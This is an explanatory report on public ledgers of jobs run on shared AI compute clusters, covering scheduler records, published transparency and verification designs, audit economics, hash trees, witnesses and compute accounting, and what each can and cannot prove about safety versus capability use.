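# Public job ledgers for shared AI compute: what they can and cannot assure

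## What a public job ledger is and what it is meant to show

A public job ledger is a published record of the computing jobs run on a shared pool of AI chips. Each job has one entry, which gives at least who ran it, when, on how many chips and for what declared purpose. The ledger is published so that outsiders can check a claim about the pool, for instance that its capacity went to safety work (research meant to make AI systems less likely to cause harm) and not to capability work (research and training meant to make AI systems able to do more).

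A public job ledger is an idea rather than an established institution. No standard defines it, and no operator of a well-known cluster publishes a ledger of exactly this kind. Operators already keep private usage records, and some proposals go further than a ledger would. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040 transparency plan*, for example, proposes a public database of researchers' activity on research clusters.

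The worry behind public job ledgers came up in the discussion of *What research commons can learn from UBI*, a forum post that proposes free shared computing for safety researchers, by analogy with a universal basic income. One commenter objected that, without some screening, nearly all the resources would go to projects the giver would not approve of. The post's author split this objection into a harm worry (someone does something dangerous with the chips) and a dilution worry (most of the computing goes to projects that have nothing to do with safety). The author conceded that small rations might limit the harm but would do nothing about dilution. Dilution is also hard to see from outside, because a chip that trains a chatbot and a chip that tests one for dangerous behaviour sit in the same rack and look the same.

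### How a shared cluster works

In AI, "compute" means processing capacity. It comes mostly from GPUs, chips originally designed for graphics but also suited to the arithmetic of AI. A cluster is a large number of these chips in one data centre, mounted in machines called nodes and joined by a fast network. Users log in to a separate machine, the login node, and send their work from there to the nodes that do the computing.

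If all the users of a shared cluster started their programs at once, the programs would compete for the same processors and memory, as RIT's *Slurm quick start tutorial* explains. So the operator installs a scheduler, a program that allocates the chips, such as the widely used Slurm. A user describes a job, meaning one piece of work such as a training run or an evaluation, and requests a number of chips for a length of time. The scheduler queues the job and, when enough chips are free, reserves them for that job alone.

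The operator's settings determine which jobs run first. On the cluster run by the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a San Francisco non-profit, priority depends on the size of the job, how long it has waited and how much compute the user's group has already used relative to other groups, according to CAIS's *What is Slurm?* A group that requests more GPUs than it needs moves down the queue.

The usual unit of compute is the chip-hour, which is one chip reserved for one hour. The running example in this report is a cluster of 1,000 chips that runs for 30 days. It has 1,000 × 24 × 30 = 720,000 chip-hours to allocate. Chip-hours measure reserved time, not how hard a chip works, so a reserved chip that sits idle uses them up as fast as one running at full load.

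Schedulers already record most of this information. ODU's *Slurm accounting* (2019), a guide from Old Dominion University, describes how Slurm gives every job a number and stores one or more records for it in an accounting database, since a job may have several steps, each with its own record. The manual page for *sacct*, the command that reads the database, lists the available fields, including the job's name, the account, the resources allocated, the running time, the energy consumed and a comment. According to the same page, job numbers can recur, and *sacct* then returns only the most recent job with a given number unless the user asks for duplicates. A ledger would therefore need to include each job's submission time as well as its number to tell such jobs apart.

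These records are meant for people who run or use the cluster. According to SchedMD, the company that maintains Slurm, the software's accounting command shows administrators everyone's jobs but by default shows ordinary users only their own. Any cluster that keeps such records therefore has the raw material for a job ledger, but outsiders lack access to the records and a reason to believe them.

### Three settings

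How much a ledger would have to prove depends on who owns the chips and what the owner has promised.

The CAIS cluster is an example of a pool reserved for safety researchers, who can use it free of charge. CAIS still lists it as an active project. CAIS's undated page *Compute Cluster* lists 256 A100 GPUs (an Nvidia chip for data centres) and limits new outside applications to researchers with AI safety grants from Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic funder. Over 30 days, 256 chips provide 184,320 chip-hours, about a quarter of the total in the running example. *Center for AI Safety 2024 Year in Review* (2024) reports around 350 researchers and 109 papers over the cluster's lifetime as of the end of 2024, with 77 of the papers from that year.

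CAIS controls what its shared compute is used for mainly by approving projects in advance. CAIS's *New Project Approval Form* limits grantees to projects that staff have approved and that focus on the safety of machine learning, and it excludes work that improves general capabilities. Lead researchers must update CAIS at three review points a year. Anyone who works outside the approved directions faces temporary or permanent suspension, but the rules don't specify how staff would detect such work. Members of an approved project have no cap on the number of GPUs or GPU-hours they use. However, no single job may run longer than 48 hours without special permission, so a ten-day training run would appear in a job record as at least five jobs. A ledger for such a pool would have to support the fairly simple claim that all of the capacity went to approved safety projects.

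A national research facility makes no such promise. Vulcan, a Canadian cluster that the University of Alberta manages with the research institute Amii, is open to all AI researchers and allows jobs of up to seven days. Capability work is legitimate on such a cluster. A ledger could still be useful for showing how much of a public resource went to safety, but its readers would have to classify the jobs instead of looking for breaches.

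The hardest case for a public job ledger is a company that promises a share of its own chips to safety. Past pledges of this sort have been broken or left too vague to check. Here one organisation owns the chips, employs the users, runs the scheduler and would write the ledger. Checking a promised share also requires knowing the company's total compute. A tenth of 1,000 chips comes to 72,000 chip-hours over 30 days, while a tenth of 5,000 chips comes to 360,000. If a company with 5,000 chips promised a tenth and delivered 72,000 chip-hours of safety work, it would have broken its promise even if its ledger recorded every job correctly. A company's ledger therefore needs a trustworthy figure for everything outside the safety share as well, whereas a pool like CAIS's can make do with a record of its own use.

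### Records that are easy to confuse with a job ledger

Several writers on AI policy have proposed a register of chips, which would record who owns or rents each AI chip and track the chip through sale, rental and destruction. The register could supply the denominator just mentioned, but it would not record what the chips did.

A register of models would list finished AI systems and their developers. It would miss much of what happens on a research cluster, such as failed runs, small experiments and evaluations of someone else's system, because this work never produces a finished model. It would miss most safety work for the same reason.

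Operators now tend to publish lists of funded projects. On its cluster page, for example, CAIS names researchers it supports and papers that came out of their work. Such a list shows that a project existed and what it produced, but not whether it used 500 chip-hours or 50,000, or what else ran on the cluster in the same month. Claims about shares of capacity depend on those quantities, so even an accurate project list cannot support them.

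### A sample entry

The invented entry below describes one job on the 1,000 chips in the running example. The right-hand column gives the source of each value.

| Field | Value | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Job number | 48213 | Machine: the scheduler assigns it |
| Submitted | Day 11, 22:40 | Machine: the system clock |
| Started | Day 12, 09:00 | Machine: the system clock |
| Running time | 48 hours | Machine: the scheduler measures it |
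| Chips reserved | 64 | Machine: the scheduler allocates them |
| Chip-hours | 3,072 | Arithmetic: 64 × 48 |
| Energy | 1,000 kWh | Machine: power sensors |
| Account | rob-07 | Machine logs the login; the operator knows whose it is |
| Fingerprint of the job script | 9f3c…a1 | Machine computes it, from a file the user supplies |
| Job name | refusal-test-3 | User declares it |
| Project | Resistance to adversarial prompts | User declares it; the operator can compare it with a list of approved projects |
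| Purpose | Safety work | User declares it |

Adversarial prompts are inputs written to make a model break its rules. The fingerprint, which cryptographers call a commitment, is a short string that fixes a file's content without revealing it.

The machine's side of the table contains only quantities, but a reader can infer a fair amount from them. CAIS's *Getting Started* shows the readout of an idle A100 drawing 85 watts, out of a maximum of 400. At those rates, 64 chips would use about 260 kWh in 48 hours if idle and about 1,230 kWh at full power. So 1,000 kWh suggests that the chips in job 48213 were busy for most of their reservation. But a test of refusals, a training run, or answering many paying customers could each use that much energy.

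Any information about what a job is for comes from the user. The sample script in the CAIS documentation requests two GPUs for up to ten minutes, names the job "Example", prints the version numbers of two programs and then sleeps for five seconds. The scheduler would run the same script under any other name, so a job's name need not describe what the job does. Even the account is limited evidence of who ran the job, because a login identifies a set of credentials, not the person using them.

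### Four questions about the record

Anyone who cites a ledger as proof that capacity went to safety is making four claims. Integrity means that nobody has changed or removed entries since their publication. Completeness means that the ledger covers all use of the capacity. Accuracy means that an entry describes the computation that ran, and purpose concerns what the work was for. The first two claims are about the ledger as a whole, while the last two have to hold for each entry. The four are easy to confuse, and job 48213 shows how each can hold while the next one fails.

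A ledger has integrity if its entries haven't changed since they were published, but it can still omit jobs. Suppose the operator published the entry on day 14, several outsiders saved copies, and all the copies match at the end of the month. Nobody has tampered with the entry. Now suppose that another team also used 200 chips for ten days, or 48,000 chip-hours, and the operator never published an entry for that job. The ledger is incomplete, even though every entry in it is the same as on the day it appeared.

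An outsider could look for use missing from the ledger by comparing recorded use with total capacity, a method called compute accounting. Suppose an operator reports 1,000 chips, which could supply 720,000 chip-hours in a 30-day month, and the published entries add up to 650,000. Idle chips and repairs might explain 22,000 of the missing 70,000 chip-hours, but the other 48,000 would still need an explanation. The method depends on an accurate capacity figure. If the operator actually has 1,200 chips, the ledger could account for all the reported capacity while leaving out 144,000 chip-hours a month.

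A ledger is complete if every chip is declared and every job is listed, so that all the chip-hours are accounted for, but its descriptions of those jobs can still be false. Job 48213 used 3,072 chip-hours whatever it computed, and the user may have named it "refusal-test-3" while training a model to write better code. The fingerprint helps a little because it ties the entry to one particular script, but a script can fetch other programs or just open a session in which the user types commands. Such sessions are ordinary practice. CAIS's *How to connect with Jupyter* explains how to start a notebook, an interactive page where users can run whatever code they like, on one of the cluster's computing nodes. An afternoon of work in a notebook counts as one job in the scheduler.

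Finally, suppose the description is true and the 64 chips spent two days attacking a model with adversarial prompts. Whether that was safety work still depends on what the work was for and where one draws the line. The team might use the results to keep the model from helping criminals, to make a more dependable commercial product, or quite possibly both. A gain in capability that results from safety work is called spillover, and CAIS's rules show how hard it is to write rules for. They exclude both work on general capabilities and work that makes a system safer *by* making it generally more capable, and they count a model's accuracy on typical tasks as a general capability. A project to stop a model from stating falsehoods could fall on either side of that line. CAIS's own list of supported work includes a method for detecting malicious Android apps, which is useful for security but which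 not everyone would call AI safety. Two well-informed reviewers could read the same unaltered, truthful entry in a complete ledger and disagree about whether it describes safety work.

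## What the published designs propose

No published design produces entries quite like the one for job 48213. The closest ones address other problems, such as enforcing an arms-control deal on AI or paying strangers to run AI models on their home computers. All keep some record of computing work, but they differ greatly in who writes it, how much of it leaves the site, and who may read it.

### A record that everyone can read

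The AI Futures Project, which writes detailed scenarios about the future of AI, published the most ambitious design in July 2026. It is part of Plan A, a proposal for the United States and China to regulate the most advanced AI development together. Neither government would trust the other, so each would need to see how the other's companies use their chips.

The project describes several arrangements and recommends the most open one, "total research transparency", in which the public would immediately see almost all algorithms, code, experiments and training runs. The project's main argument is that governments would make better rules if outside experts could examine the evidence. Otherwise, officials would depend on the regulated companies' employees, who have a large conflict of interest.

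The plan separates data centres by function. Inference data centres would use trained models to answer customers' requests. They would accept any request, but run only models from an approved list and send out only those models' outputs. R&D data centres would handle experiments and training runs, so they would contain everything a company needs to make a new model. Companies would still own and operate the R&D centres, which would stand together on shared campuses. American and Chinese auditors would use their own monitoring devices to make sure that each company's machines log what they do.

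The information from the R&D centres would end up in three databases:

| Database | Contents | Who can read it |
|---|---|---|
| Opaque internal | Model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), activations (the values a model computes along the way), some datasets and some training settings | No human, inside or outside |
| Transparent internal | Everything else, including code, prompts and the models' written reasoning | People inside the data centre's security boundary |
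| Transparent public | All information that enters or leaves the data centre, researchers' activity on the clusters, and queries from the public | Everyone |

Anyone could request material from the transparent internal database, and the system would copy everything that leaves into a free public database. The system would limit outgoing information to about 1 megabyte a second, mainly to protect the weights from theft, and people who want to take information out would bid for space in a continuous auction. A model with a trillion weights takes up 2 terabytes at two bytes per weight, so a thief using the whole channel would need about 23 days to get it out. Algorithms take up far less space, and the project expects almost all of them to become public at once.

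Suppose job 48213 ran in such a data centre. The researcher, who works outside, sends in a script and a set of adversarial prompts. Both appear in the public database because they crossed the boundary, and so does a log of what the researcher does on the cluster. The 64 chips then load the model. Its weights and activations stay in the opaque database, which even the researcher can't view, while the model's written reasoning goes into the transparent internal database along with the code and prompts.

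Two days later the researcher wants the results. A table of refusal rates is a few kilobytes. Full transcripts of 100,000 test conversations, at 5 kilobytes each, total 500 megabytes and would fill the channel for just over eight minutes. The researcher bids for that space, and rivals can read the transcripts as soon as they come out.

A stranger who suspects that the job "refusal-test-3" was something else could bid for the rest of its records. It might be cheaper to have an AI inside the data centre read them and write a short report. The stranger could also buy computing time in the R&D centre and run a new experiment on the same model, because the plan gives any paying member of the public the same access as a company's own researchers. That access includes intermediate versions of models still in training. The public database would log the stranger's queries too.

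*AI 2040*, the scenario that presents Plan A, includes an example of outsiders using the record. In 2031 a Chinese company gets interesting early results in continual learning, which might lead to AI that learns on the job from fairly little data. Companies and nonprofits worldwide quickly notice, and a frantic discussion begins. They recognise the work from the research itself rather than from a label such as the "Purpose" field in the sample entry. The episode is fiction, so it is evidence only of how the record is expected to work.

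The AI Futures Project argues that open logs would deter cheating because a cheat could not predict what analyses the public would run on them, whereas a small team of overstretched auditors would probably be easier to outwit. This argument is persuasive when a job's purpose is clear from its code, but less so when the purpose depends on the data, because the opaque database would hold some datasets. The same code can train a model to refuse dangerous requests or to write better programs, depending on the training examples. If those examples were hidden, readers would know that a training run took place but not what the model was trained to do.

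A company with something to hide could also try to outbid its critics in the auction for the outgoing channel. It would have to keep outbidding them, though, and everyone could see what it had bought.

Anyone who wanted to know what share of capacity went to safety would face further work. The plan describes no standard entry with chips and hours, so readers would have to reconstruct those quantities from the logs. They would also have to look beyond the R&D centres, because the plan treats inference differently according to risk:

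- AI systems that do AI research run inside the R&D centres, under special controls.
- AI systems used in dangerous fields, such as research relevant to engineered pandemics, run in the inference centres and must leave logs. Guards would physically carry these logs to the R&D centres for safety researchers to study.
- Chatbots and most corporate uses may run without any stored record, provided that the model is behind the frontier.

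Because this last group leaves no record, the logs alone could not supply the total against which to measure a company's promised share.

### Redacted reports for the public

The AI Futures Project also describes a more closed arrangement called "filtered transparency". Researchers and chips sit together inside a security boundary, along with American and Chinese auditors who see enough to verify the agreement. Model weights leave for the inference centres, and researchers can go home. The auditors write reports on topics such as the models' current capabilities. Both governments must approve what leaves the boundary, and the public might receive redacted versions of the reports. Depending on how much is redacted, the arrangement can come close to total research transparency or leave outsiders knowing very little.

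Publishing redacted reports instead of a public database would leak fewer algorithms to secret projects elsewhere, although the project considers poor regulation the greater danger. It would also make claims about safety compute harder to check. Instead of looking up job 48213 and forming their own opinion, readers would learn at most what the auditors had concluded about such work, and only when the report came out.

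A still stricter arrangement would prevent researchers and auditors from leaving the site or communicating with anyone outside, because people can memorise algorithms. Outsiders would then have almost no means of oversight and would have to trust the auditors completely.

Some evidence of what redaction is like in practice comes from METR, which evaluates AI models independently of the companies that make them. In Planned Obsolescence's *total research transparency would be nice*, a member of METR's staff describes preparing a public report on the risk that companies lose control of their AI systems. METR sent the companies a questionnaire, and every question needed an obvious connection to that risk. For example, METR could ask whether a model reasoned in a form that people can't read, but could not ask a company to describe its training process in detail.

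Lawyers and communications staff at the companies reviewed the answers, and the companies could redact anything they chose. For months, only a small group at METR could see and discuss all the material. When the group could finally talk to more people, new considerations came up. The METR staff member would welcome total research transparency but expects something more limited, built on outside auditors. That seems the safer forecast, because total transparency would require companies to give up extremely valuable secrets and the United States to give up much of its lead over China.

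*A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* would instead collect the evidence with network taps, which copy the traffic between machines in a data centre. The system would commit to its records immediately by fixing their fingerprints, and a verifier would later examine a random sample on computers with no outside connection. The verifier could use the sample to distinguish training from inference, or to check that a data centre ran only approved models. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* presents the design as a working draft for agreements between rival states, so the record is not meant for the public. But taps might also suit a company's job ledger, because they should pick up traffic from jobs the company left out.

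### Records that cloud providers keep for regulators

Many AI developers rent chips from cloud companies, which have to keep records to bill them. In *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) proposed that regulators use those records to oversee the developers of the most advanced AI, because developers' reports about themselves may be unreliable. Cloud companies would give regulators high-level usage figures on request. More detailed records would stay confidential unless enforcement or a court case required them. Heim and colleagues also wanted governments to receive anonymous totals to help them make policy, but they did not propose a public list of jobs.

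They compared the information that providers hold with what customers could do to falsify it:

| Information | Do providers collect it? | Can customers falsify or disguise it? |
|---|---|---|
| Names, addresses, payment details | Yes | Much of it |
| Type of hardware and hours of use | Yes, for billing | Hardly or not at all |
| Power consumption and traffic between machines | Yes | To some extent, probably with a loss of performance |
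| How hard each chip is working | Some providers do | To some extent, probably with a loss of performance |
| Code, data and training settings | No | Providers typically can't inspect it |

As in the sample entry, the most reliable information is about how much compute was used. A regulator could add up a customer's total use without knowing what the jobs were. If a customer spread its work over several providers, the regulator would need their records in a common format.

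Heim and colleagues suggest that providers ask customers to declare how they intend to use the hardware. Software would compare the declaration with the job's technical pattern, and staff would follow up doubtful cases. When the paper was written, a large training run would typically have used tens of thousands of chips at a fairly constant load, with little internet traffic. Earlier researchers had built classifiers that could identify, with 95% accuracy, which of ten model designs an AI job used.

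Heim and colleagues warn against reading too much into that figure. The researchers had mostly run the jobs themselves, on only a few hardware configurations, and customers might disguise their work. Even a 5% error rate could be too high, since it would mislabel 500 jobs a month on a cluster that runs 10,000.

The classifiers sort jobs by technical type, not by purpose. Heim and colleagues concluded that providers could not verify which training data a customer had used, or whether the customer had run a particular evaluation, without seeing the customer's code or data. Job 48213 is an evaluation, so its provider could confirm how many chip-hours it used, but not that the customer had run that evaluation. Heim and colleagues hope future hardware will let customers prove such details without revealing anything else.

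The proposal is also stronger when the provider and the customer are separate companies. Several leading AI developers run their own data centres or have exclusive partnerships with a cloud company. Heim and colleagues would apply the rules to internal use as well, so that a company couldn't avoid them by claiming it isn't a customer. But a company that provides its own compute would still be recording its own conduct.

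### Receipts between strangers

Some small networks let people run AI models on one another's machines. The person who sends a request can't see whether the remote machine did the work, and the machine's owner wants to be sure of payment. The networks therefore issue a receipt for each job, which makes them the closest thing to a working job ledger.

Graze runs one such network, a small cooperative called co/core, on ATProto, the open protocol behind the social network Bluesky. Each new user gets a credit of a million tokens (a token is a short piece of text, and AI services usually charge by the token). If a request uses 10,000 tokens, the system takes 10,000 from the requester's account, credits 9,500 to the owner of the machine that ran the request and puts 500 into a common fund. All active users receive a monthly dividend from the fund.

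In co/core, the two parties to a job sign a record that it took place. Graze wants a record of who did what work for whom that no single database owner can switch off. The record refers to the work, but the work is "unobserved and off-protocol". Graze calls co/core an experiment with only one exchange running so far, and warns people not to trust it with confidential work.

Lin and Zhang (2026), in *A Compute Center Anyone Can Join*, set out a more demanding system, the Open Inference Market. A job passes through it in four steps:

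1. A gateway, the service that matches requests with machines, signs an "envelope" before the job starts. The envelope fixes the price, the deadline, the settings and the software versions, and it includes fingerprints of the model and the input.
2. The machine's owner, called the worker, runs the job and returns the output. The worker and the gateway then sign a receipt with the output's fingerprint, the amount of use and the payment due.
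3. The receipt goes into a public append-only log. The operator can add entries but can't remove or change any unnoticed, thanks to the same kind of mathematics that protects public logs of website certificates. The log contains no prompts or outputs.
4. The worker waits several days for the money, and during this time an audit may take place.

Audits are meant to catch workers that save money by running a smaller model than the customer requested. Checking an answer takes about as much compute as producing it, so the system checks only a random few. It publishes a random number after the receipt has entered the log. Anyone can combine this number with the receipt's fingerprint to get a value between 0 and 1, and the system audits the job if the value is below a published audit rate. Workers therefore can't know in advance which jobs the system will audit, and the operator can't secretly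 exempt workers it favors. In the simplest kind of audit, another machine repeats the job and compares the outputs.

A worker who fails an audit loses all earnings that are still pending. Let *r* be the payment for a job, *E* the pending earnings, *p* the audit rate and *d* the chance that an audit detects cheating. If honest work is profitable at all, a cheat saves less than *r* on each job. Even without a deposit, cheating therefore doesn't pay as long as

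*p* × *d* × *E* ≥ *r*.

A worker who completes 2,000 jobs a day and waits seven days for payment has 14,000 payments pending. If audits detect 90% of cheating, the system needs to audit at least one job in 12,600, or roughly one every six days. Lin and Zhang double that rate for safety, to about one audit every three days. A busier worker has more pending pay to lose, so the system can audit a smaller share of that worker's jobs, and the daily number of audits per worker stays the same.

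Mistaken verdicts limit this method. Let *f* be the chance that an audit condemns an honest job. On average, an honest worker loses a share of income equal to *p* × *f* × *E* / *r*. Suppose workers will tolerate a loss of 1%. Both conditions can hold only if *f* is at most 1% of *d*, so an audit that catches 90% of cheating may condemn no more than 0.9% of honest jobs. If *f* exceeds that limit, no audit rate works, however long workers wait for their pay.

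These results come from a simplified model in which workers are indifferent to risk and auditors never collude with them. Lin and Zhang point to BeeNet, a live network with signed receipts, a seven-day wait and audits by its operator. All 32 requests they sent it succeeded, but they could not verify how it worked internally. They place BeeNet at the first stage of their scheme, where users must still rely on the operator for the accounts and the audit verdicts.

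The same penalties would be difficult to apply to a company that has promised compute for safety. The company runs jobs for itself, so it has no pending pay to forfeit. A false entry might also be worth far more to it than the cost of one job, whereas Lin and Zhang count only the computing costs saved by cheating. If the gain were 100 times the payment, the highest tolerable rate of mistaken verdicts would fall from 0.9% to 0.009%. Regulators or funders could set a different penalty, such as a fine or the loss of a grant, but someone outside the company would have to impose it.

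*AI Attestation Receipts* (2026), a draft for a possible internet standard, explains that the key inside a receipt can show that the receipt hasn't been changed since it was signed, but not who issued it. Readers need to get the issuer's key from another source to tell a genuine receipt from one that a stranger has made and signed.

All of these receipts cover delivery and payment. Suppose a researcher sends 1,000 adversarial prompts through Lin and Zhang's market to find weaknesses that a developer can repair, and a criminal sends the same 1,000 prompts to find one that works. Their receipts would list the same model, settings and price. Both jobs would pass an audit, because the worker ran the right model on the right input. A customer has no reason to want more than that, but someone checking a promise about safety research also needs to know what the job was for.

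### Calls for adoption

Policy proposals have begun to include related ideas. In 2026 the Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, made 23 recommendations about using AI to automate AI research. It called on the leading companies to publish information about trends and risks in that automation. It also proposed a consortium, led jointly by industry and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, to coordinate building a "fully verifiable data center".

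IFP's proposal for slowing dangerous research would require records of each job's purpose. If automated research passed a risk threshold, policymakers would encourage companies to move chips and staff into other work, such as serving customers or making AI research safer. An inspector could fairly easily check that a company had moved chips from training to serving customers, because the two have different technical patterns. If the company said it had moved them to safety research, the inspector would have to distinguish that research from the work the company was supposed to cut back.

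## What mathematics can guarantee about the record

Cryptography can expose later changes to a ledger's entries, and arithmetic can put an upper limit on how much compute use an operator could have left out. Statistics gives the number of entries an auditor must check to have a good chance of finding a false one. Mathematics is of little help to an inspector who has to tell safety research from other research, because that is a question of purpose.

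### Building a hash tree from four jobs

The basic tool is a hash function, a program that turns a file of any length into a short string like the fingerprint in the sample entry. The widely used SHA-256 produces 256-bit strings. The same file always gives the same hash, but changing one character gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same SHA-256 hash, so the hash can identify the file.

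An operator could publish a separate hash for every job, but readers would then have to store thousands of them. A hash tree, also called a Merkle tree, combines them into one. Suppose a ledger has four entries, for jobs 48211 to 48214. The operator builds the tree from the bottom up:

1. Hash each entry separately. This gives four hashes, A, B, C and D.
2. Join A to B and hash the result to get AB. Do the same with C and D to get CD.
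3. Join AB to CD and hash the result to get ABCD, the root of the tree.

```
                 ABCD  (root)
               /      \
            AB          CD
          /    \      /    \
         A      B    C      D
         |      |    |      |
      48211  48212  48213  48214
```

The root depends on every character of every entry. Suppose the operator later changes job 48213 from 64 chips to 32. The altered entry no longer hashes to C, so CD changes, and so does the root, ABCD. Anyone who saved the old root can rebuild the tree from the current entries and see that the two roots differ.

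*Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (Laurie, Messeri and Stradling), the specification for public logs of website certificates, allows the tree to be lopsided, so the number of entries doesn't have to be a power of two. With seven entries, for example, the first four form one branch and the last three form the other. The operator also puts one marker in front of an entry before hashing it and a different marker in front of a pair of hashes. Without the markers, someone could present the joined text of A and B as a ledger entry, since it would hash to AB.

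The method works only if somebody keeps the old roots. Otherwise the operator could alter an entry and rebuild the tree, and nobody could tell. *Verifiable data structures*, transparency.dev's guide to software for such logs, therefore advises operators to share their roots widely and readers to store copies. The operator also signs each root with a private key, so it can't later deny having issued it.

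### Checking one entry, then checking the whole history

A reader can check the entry for job 48213 without downloading the others. The reader gets that entry and asks the operator for two hashes, D and AB. Hashing the entry gives C. Joining C to D and hashing gives CD, and joining AB to CD and hashing gives a root. If this matches the root the reader already holds, the exact text of the entry is in the ledger. Cryptographers call the two extra hashes an inclusion proof. An operator that had altered the entry would need false values for D and AB that still produced the same root, and nobody knows how to find them.

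Inclusion proofs stay short because doubling the ledger adds only one hash. A proof for a ledger of 10,000 jobs needs at most 14 hashes, or 448 bytes, and one for a million jobs needs at most 20. But readers have to check the proof. As transparency.dev points out, an operator could alter a record and leave the hashes unchanged, and a reader who skipped the check wouldn't notice.

A second kind of proof deals with growth. After the first three jobs, the root is the hash of AB joined to C. When the operator adds job 48214, the root becomes ABCD, and a reader who saved the old root can no longer compare the two directly. The operator therefore sends AB, C and D. With these the reader makes two calculations:

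- AB joined to C has to give the old root.
- C joined to D gives CD, and AB joined to CD has to give the new root.

If both results match, the first three entries are unchanged and in the same order, and the new entry comes after them. This is a consistency proof. It can be shorter when the old tree is a complete branch of the new one. For example, to show that a ledger of seven jobs extends the ledger of four, the operator sends one hash, which covers the last three jobs. A consistency proof for a ledger of *n* entries needs at most ⌈log₂ *n*⌉ + 1 hashes. A funder could save the 32-byte root every evening and check the next day that nothing had disappeared. For a ledger of 10,000 jobs, this would take at most 15 hashes.

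Speed isn't an obstacle either. Crosby and Wallach's *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* presents a tree of this kind, designed for logs whose operators aren't trusted. The tree handled more than 1,750 new entries a second in their tests, so it could record a month's 10,000 jobs in under six seconds.

The tree alone doesn't keep an operator honest. Crosby and Wallach rely on auditors who challenge the operator to prove that entries are still present and that the log agrees with its earlier versions. Independent researchers who submit jobs to a pool could audit their own entries. A company that both submits the jobs and writes the ledger would need outside auditors.

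### When readers see different ledgers

An operator can pass all these checks and still deceive its readers by keeping two ledgers. It could show a safety funder a version in which job 48213 is safety work, and show investors another in which the same job is product development. Each version has its own root and is consistent with its own past, so both groups receive valid inclusion and consistency proofs every day. Laurie and colleagues acknowledge this weakness in their system. They conclude that users have to treat each log as a trusted third party, and leave the remedies to other work.

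The two groups could expose the fraud by comparing roots for the same number of entries. Since the operator signed both roots, it couldn't blame the difference on a faulty connection. But a funder and an investor may never talk to each other, so someone needs to be responsible for comparing the roots.

Independent witnesses can check that each new version of the ledger extends the last version they approved. A witness stores the latest root it has approved. When the operator publishes a new root, the witness asks for a consistency proof and signs the root if the proof is valid. It never signs two different roots for a ledger of the same length. Readers accept only roots that enough witnesses have signed.

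The number of signatures needed depends on how many witnesses might be corrupt. Suppose there are five witnesses and readers require four signatures. Two conflicting roots would need eight signatures in total, so at least three witnesses would have to sign both. One or two corrupt witnesses couldn't get both roots accepted, but three could. In general, with *w* witnesses and *s* required signatures, at least 2*s* − *w* witnesses have to cheat.

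Witnesses see only hashes, so a company could let a rival or a university serve as a witness without revealing anything about its research. Witnesses need to be independent of the operator. Five that all depend on the same company for money are not much better than one.

### Publishing the details later

A hash also lets an operator commit to a detail today and publish it later. The adversarial prompts in job 48213 might help criminals if the operator released them at once. The operator could instead put a hash of the prompt file in the entry and release the file six months later, after developers had repaired the weaknesses the prompts exploit. Anyone could then hash the file and compare the result with the entry, so the operator couldn't quietly substitute a milder set of prompts.

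A plain hash doesn't hide a value that readers can guess. If a job's purpose is either "safety work" or "capability work", a reader can hash both phrases and see which one matches. The operator therefore joins the value to a long random number before hashing, and reveals the number along with the value. With a 128-bit number, a reader would have to try about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possibilities. An operator could also commit to each field of an entry separately, then reveal the number of chips while keeping the project's name secret.

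Nothing forces the operator to reveal the file, so a funder would have to set a deadline in advance and treat missing it as a breach.

The hash also shows only that a prompt file existed when the operator published the entry, not that job 48213 used it. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes placing a tamper-proof security processor next to each AI chip. The processor would issue receipts with hashes of the data the chip had processed, so a developer could later prove to auditors which data it had used. The auditors might have to see the data, though.

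Zero-knowledge proofs could avoid that, because they show that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, describes a scheme called ZkAudit. The developer first commits to its training data and the finished model, and proves that the model was trained on that data. Auditors can then ask for calculations on the committed data and model. According to the survey, however, proving facts about training is substantially harder than proving facts about a model's use. *Training Witnesses* (2026) describes several of the existing cryptographic certificates for training as restricted to tiny models. These proofs aren't yet a realistic option for a busy research cluster.

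Even a perfect hash tree preserves false entries as well as true ones. If a job is falsely named "refusal-test-3", that name stays in the ledger permanently, with valid proofs. Certificate logs have the same limit. They don't stop anyone from issuing a bad certificate, but they allow others to notice it. False entries in a job ledger are harder to notice, because a website's owner knows which certificates they ordered, while few outsiders know what a cluster was supposed to be running on a given day.

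A permanent false entry is still useful as evidence. If an employee later reveals what job 48213 really did, the operator can't alter the entry and claim it was correct all along. An operator that expects this might be more careful about what it writes.

### Accounting for every chip-hour

A hash tree contains only what the operator put into it, so it can't reveal a job that never got an entry. Compute accounting approaches that problem from the other side. Every chip-hour in the pool has to belong somewhere:

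capacity = recorded jobs + idle time + maintenance + unexplained use

The 1,000 chips in the running example supply 720,000 chip-hours in 30 days. Suppose one month's figures are as follows:

| | Chip-hours | Share of capacity |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded jobs | 600,000 | 83.3% |
| Idle time | 72,000 | 10.0% |
| Maintenance | 14,400 | 2.0% |
| Unexplained use | 33,600 | 4.7% |
| **Capacity** | **720,000** | **100%** |

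The unexplained part is equivalent to about 47 chips running all month. To find out what someone could have done with them, it helps to convert chip-hours into operations, the individual calculations that a chip performs. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026), which proposes audits of cloud companies, gives the formula:

operations = peak operations per second × utilisation × seconds × number of chips

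Utilisation is the fraction of its peak speed that a chip achieves in practice. If the peak is 10¹⁵ operations per second and utilisation is 40%, each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second. The 33,600 unexplained chip-hours then come to 33,600 × 3,600 × 4 × 10¹⁴, or about 4.8 × 10²² operations. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per weight for each token of text. By that rule, 4.8 × 10²² operations would be enough to train a model with 8 billion weights on a trillion tokens.

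That figure is uncertain because utilisation varies. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) puts it anywhere from below 1% to around 90%, depending on the type of work, hardware and software. The same 33,600 chip-hours would yield 1.2 × 10²¹ operations at 1% utilisation and 1.1 × 10²³ at 90%.

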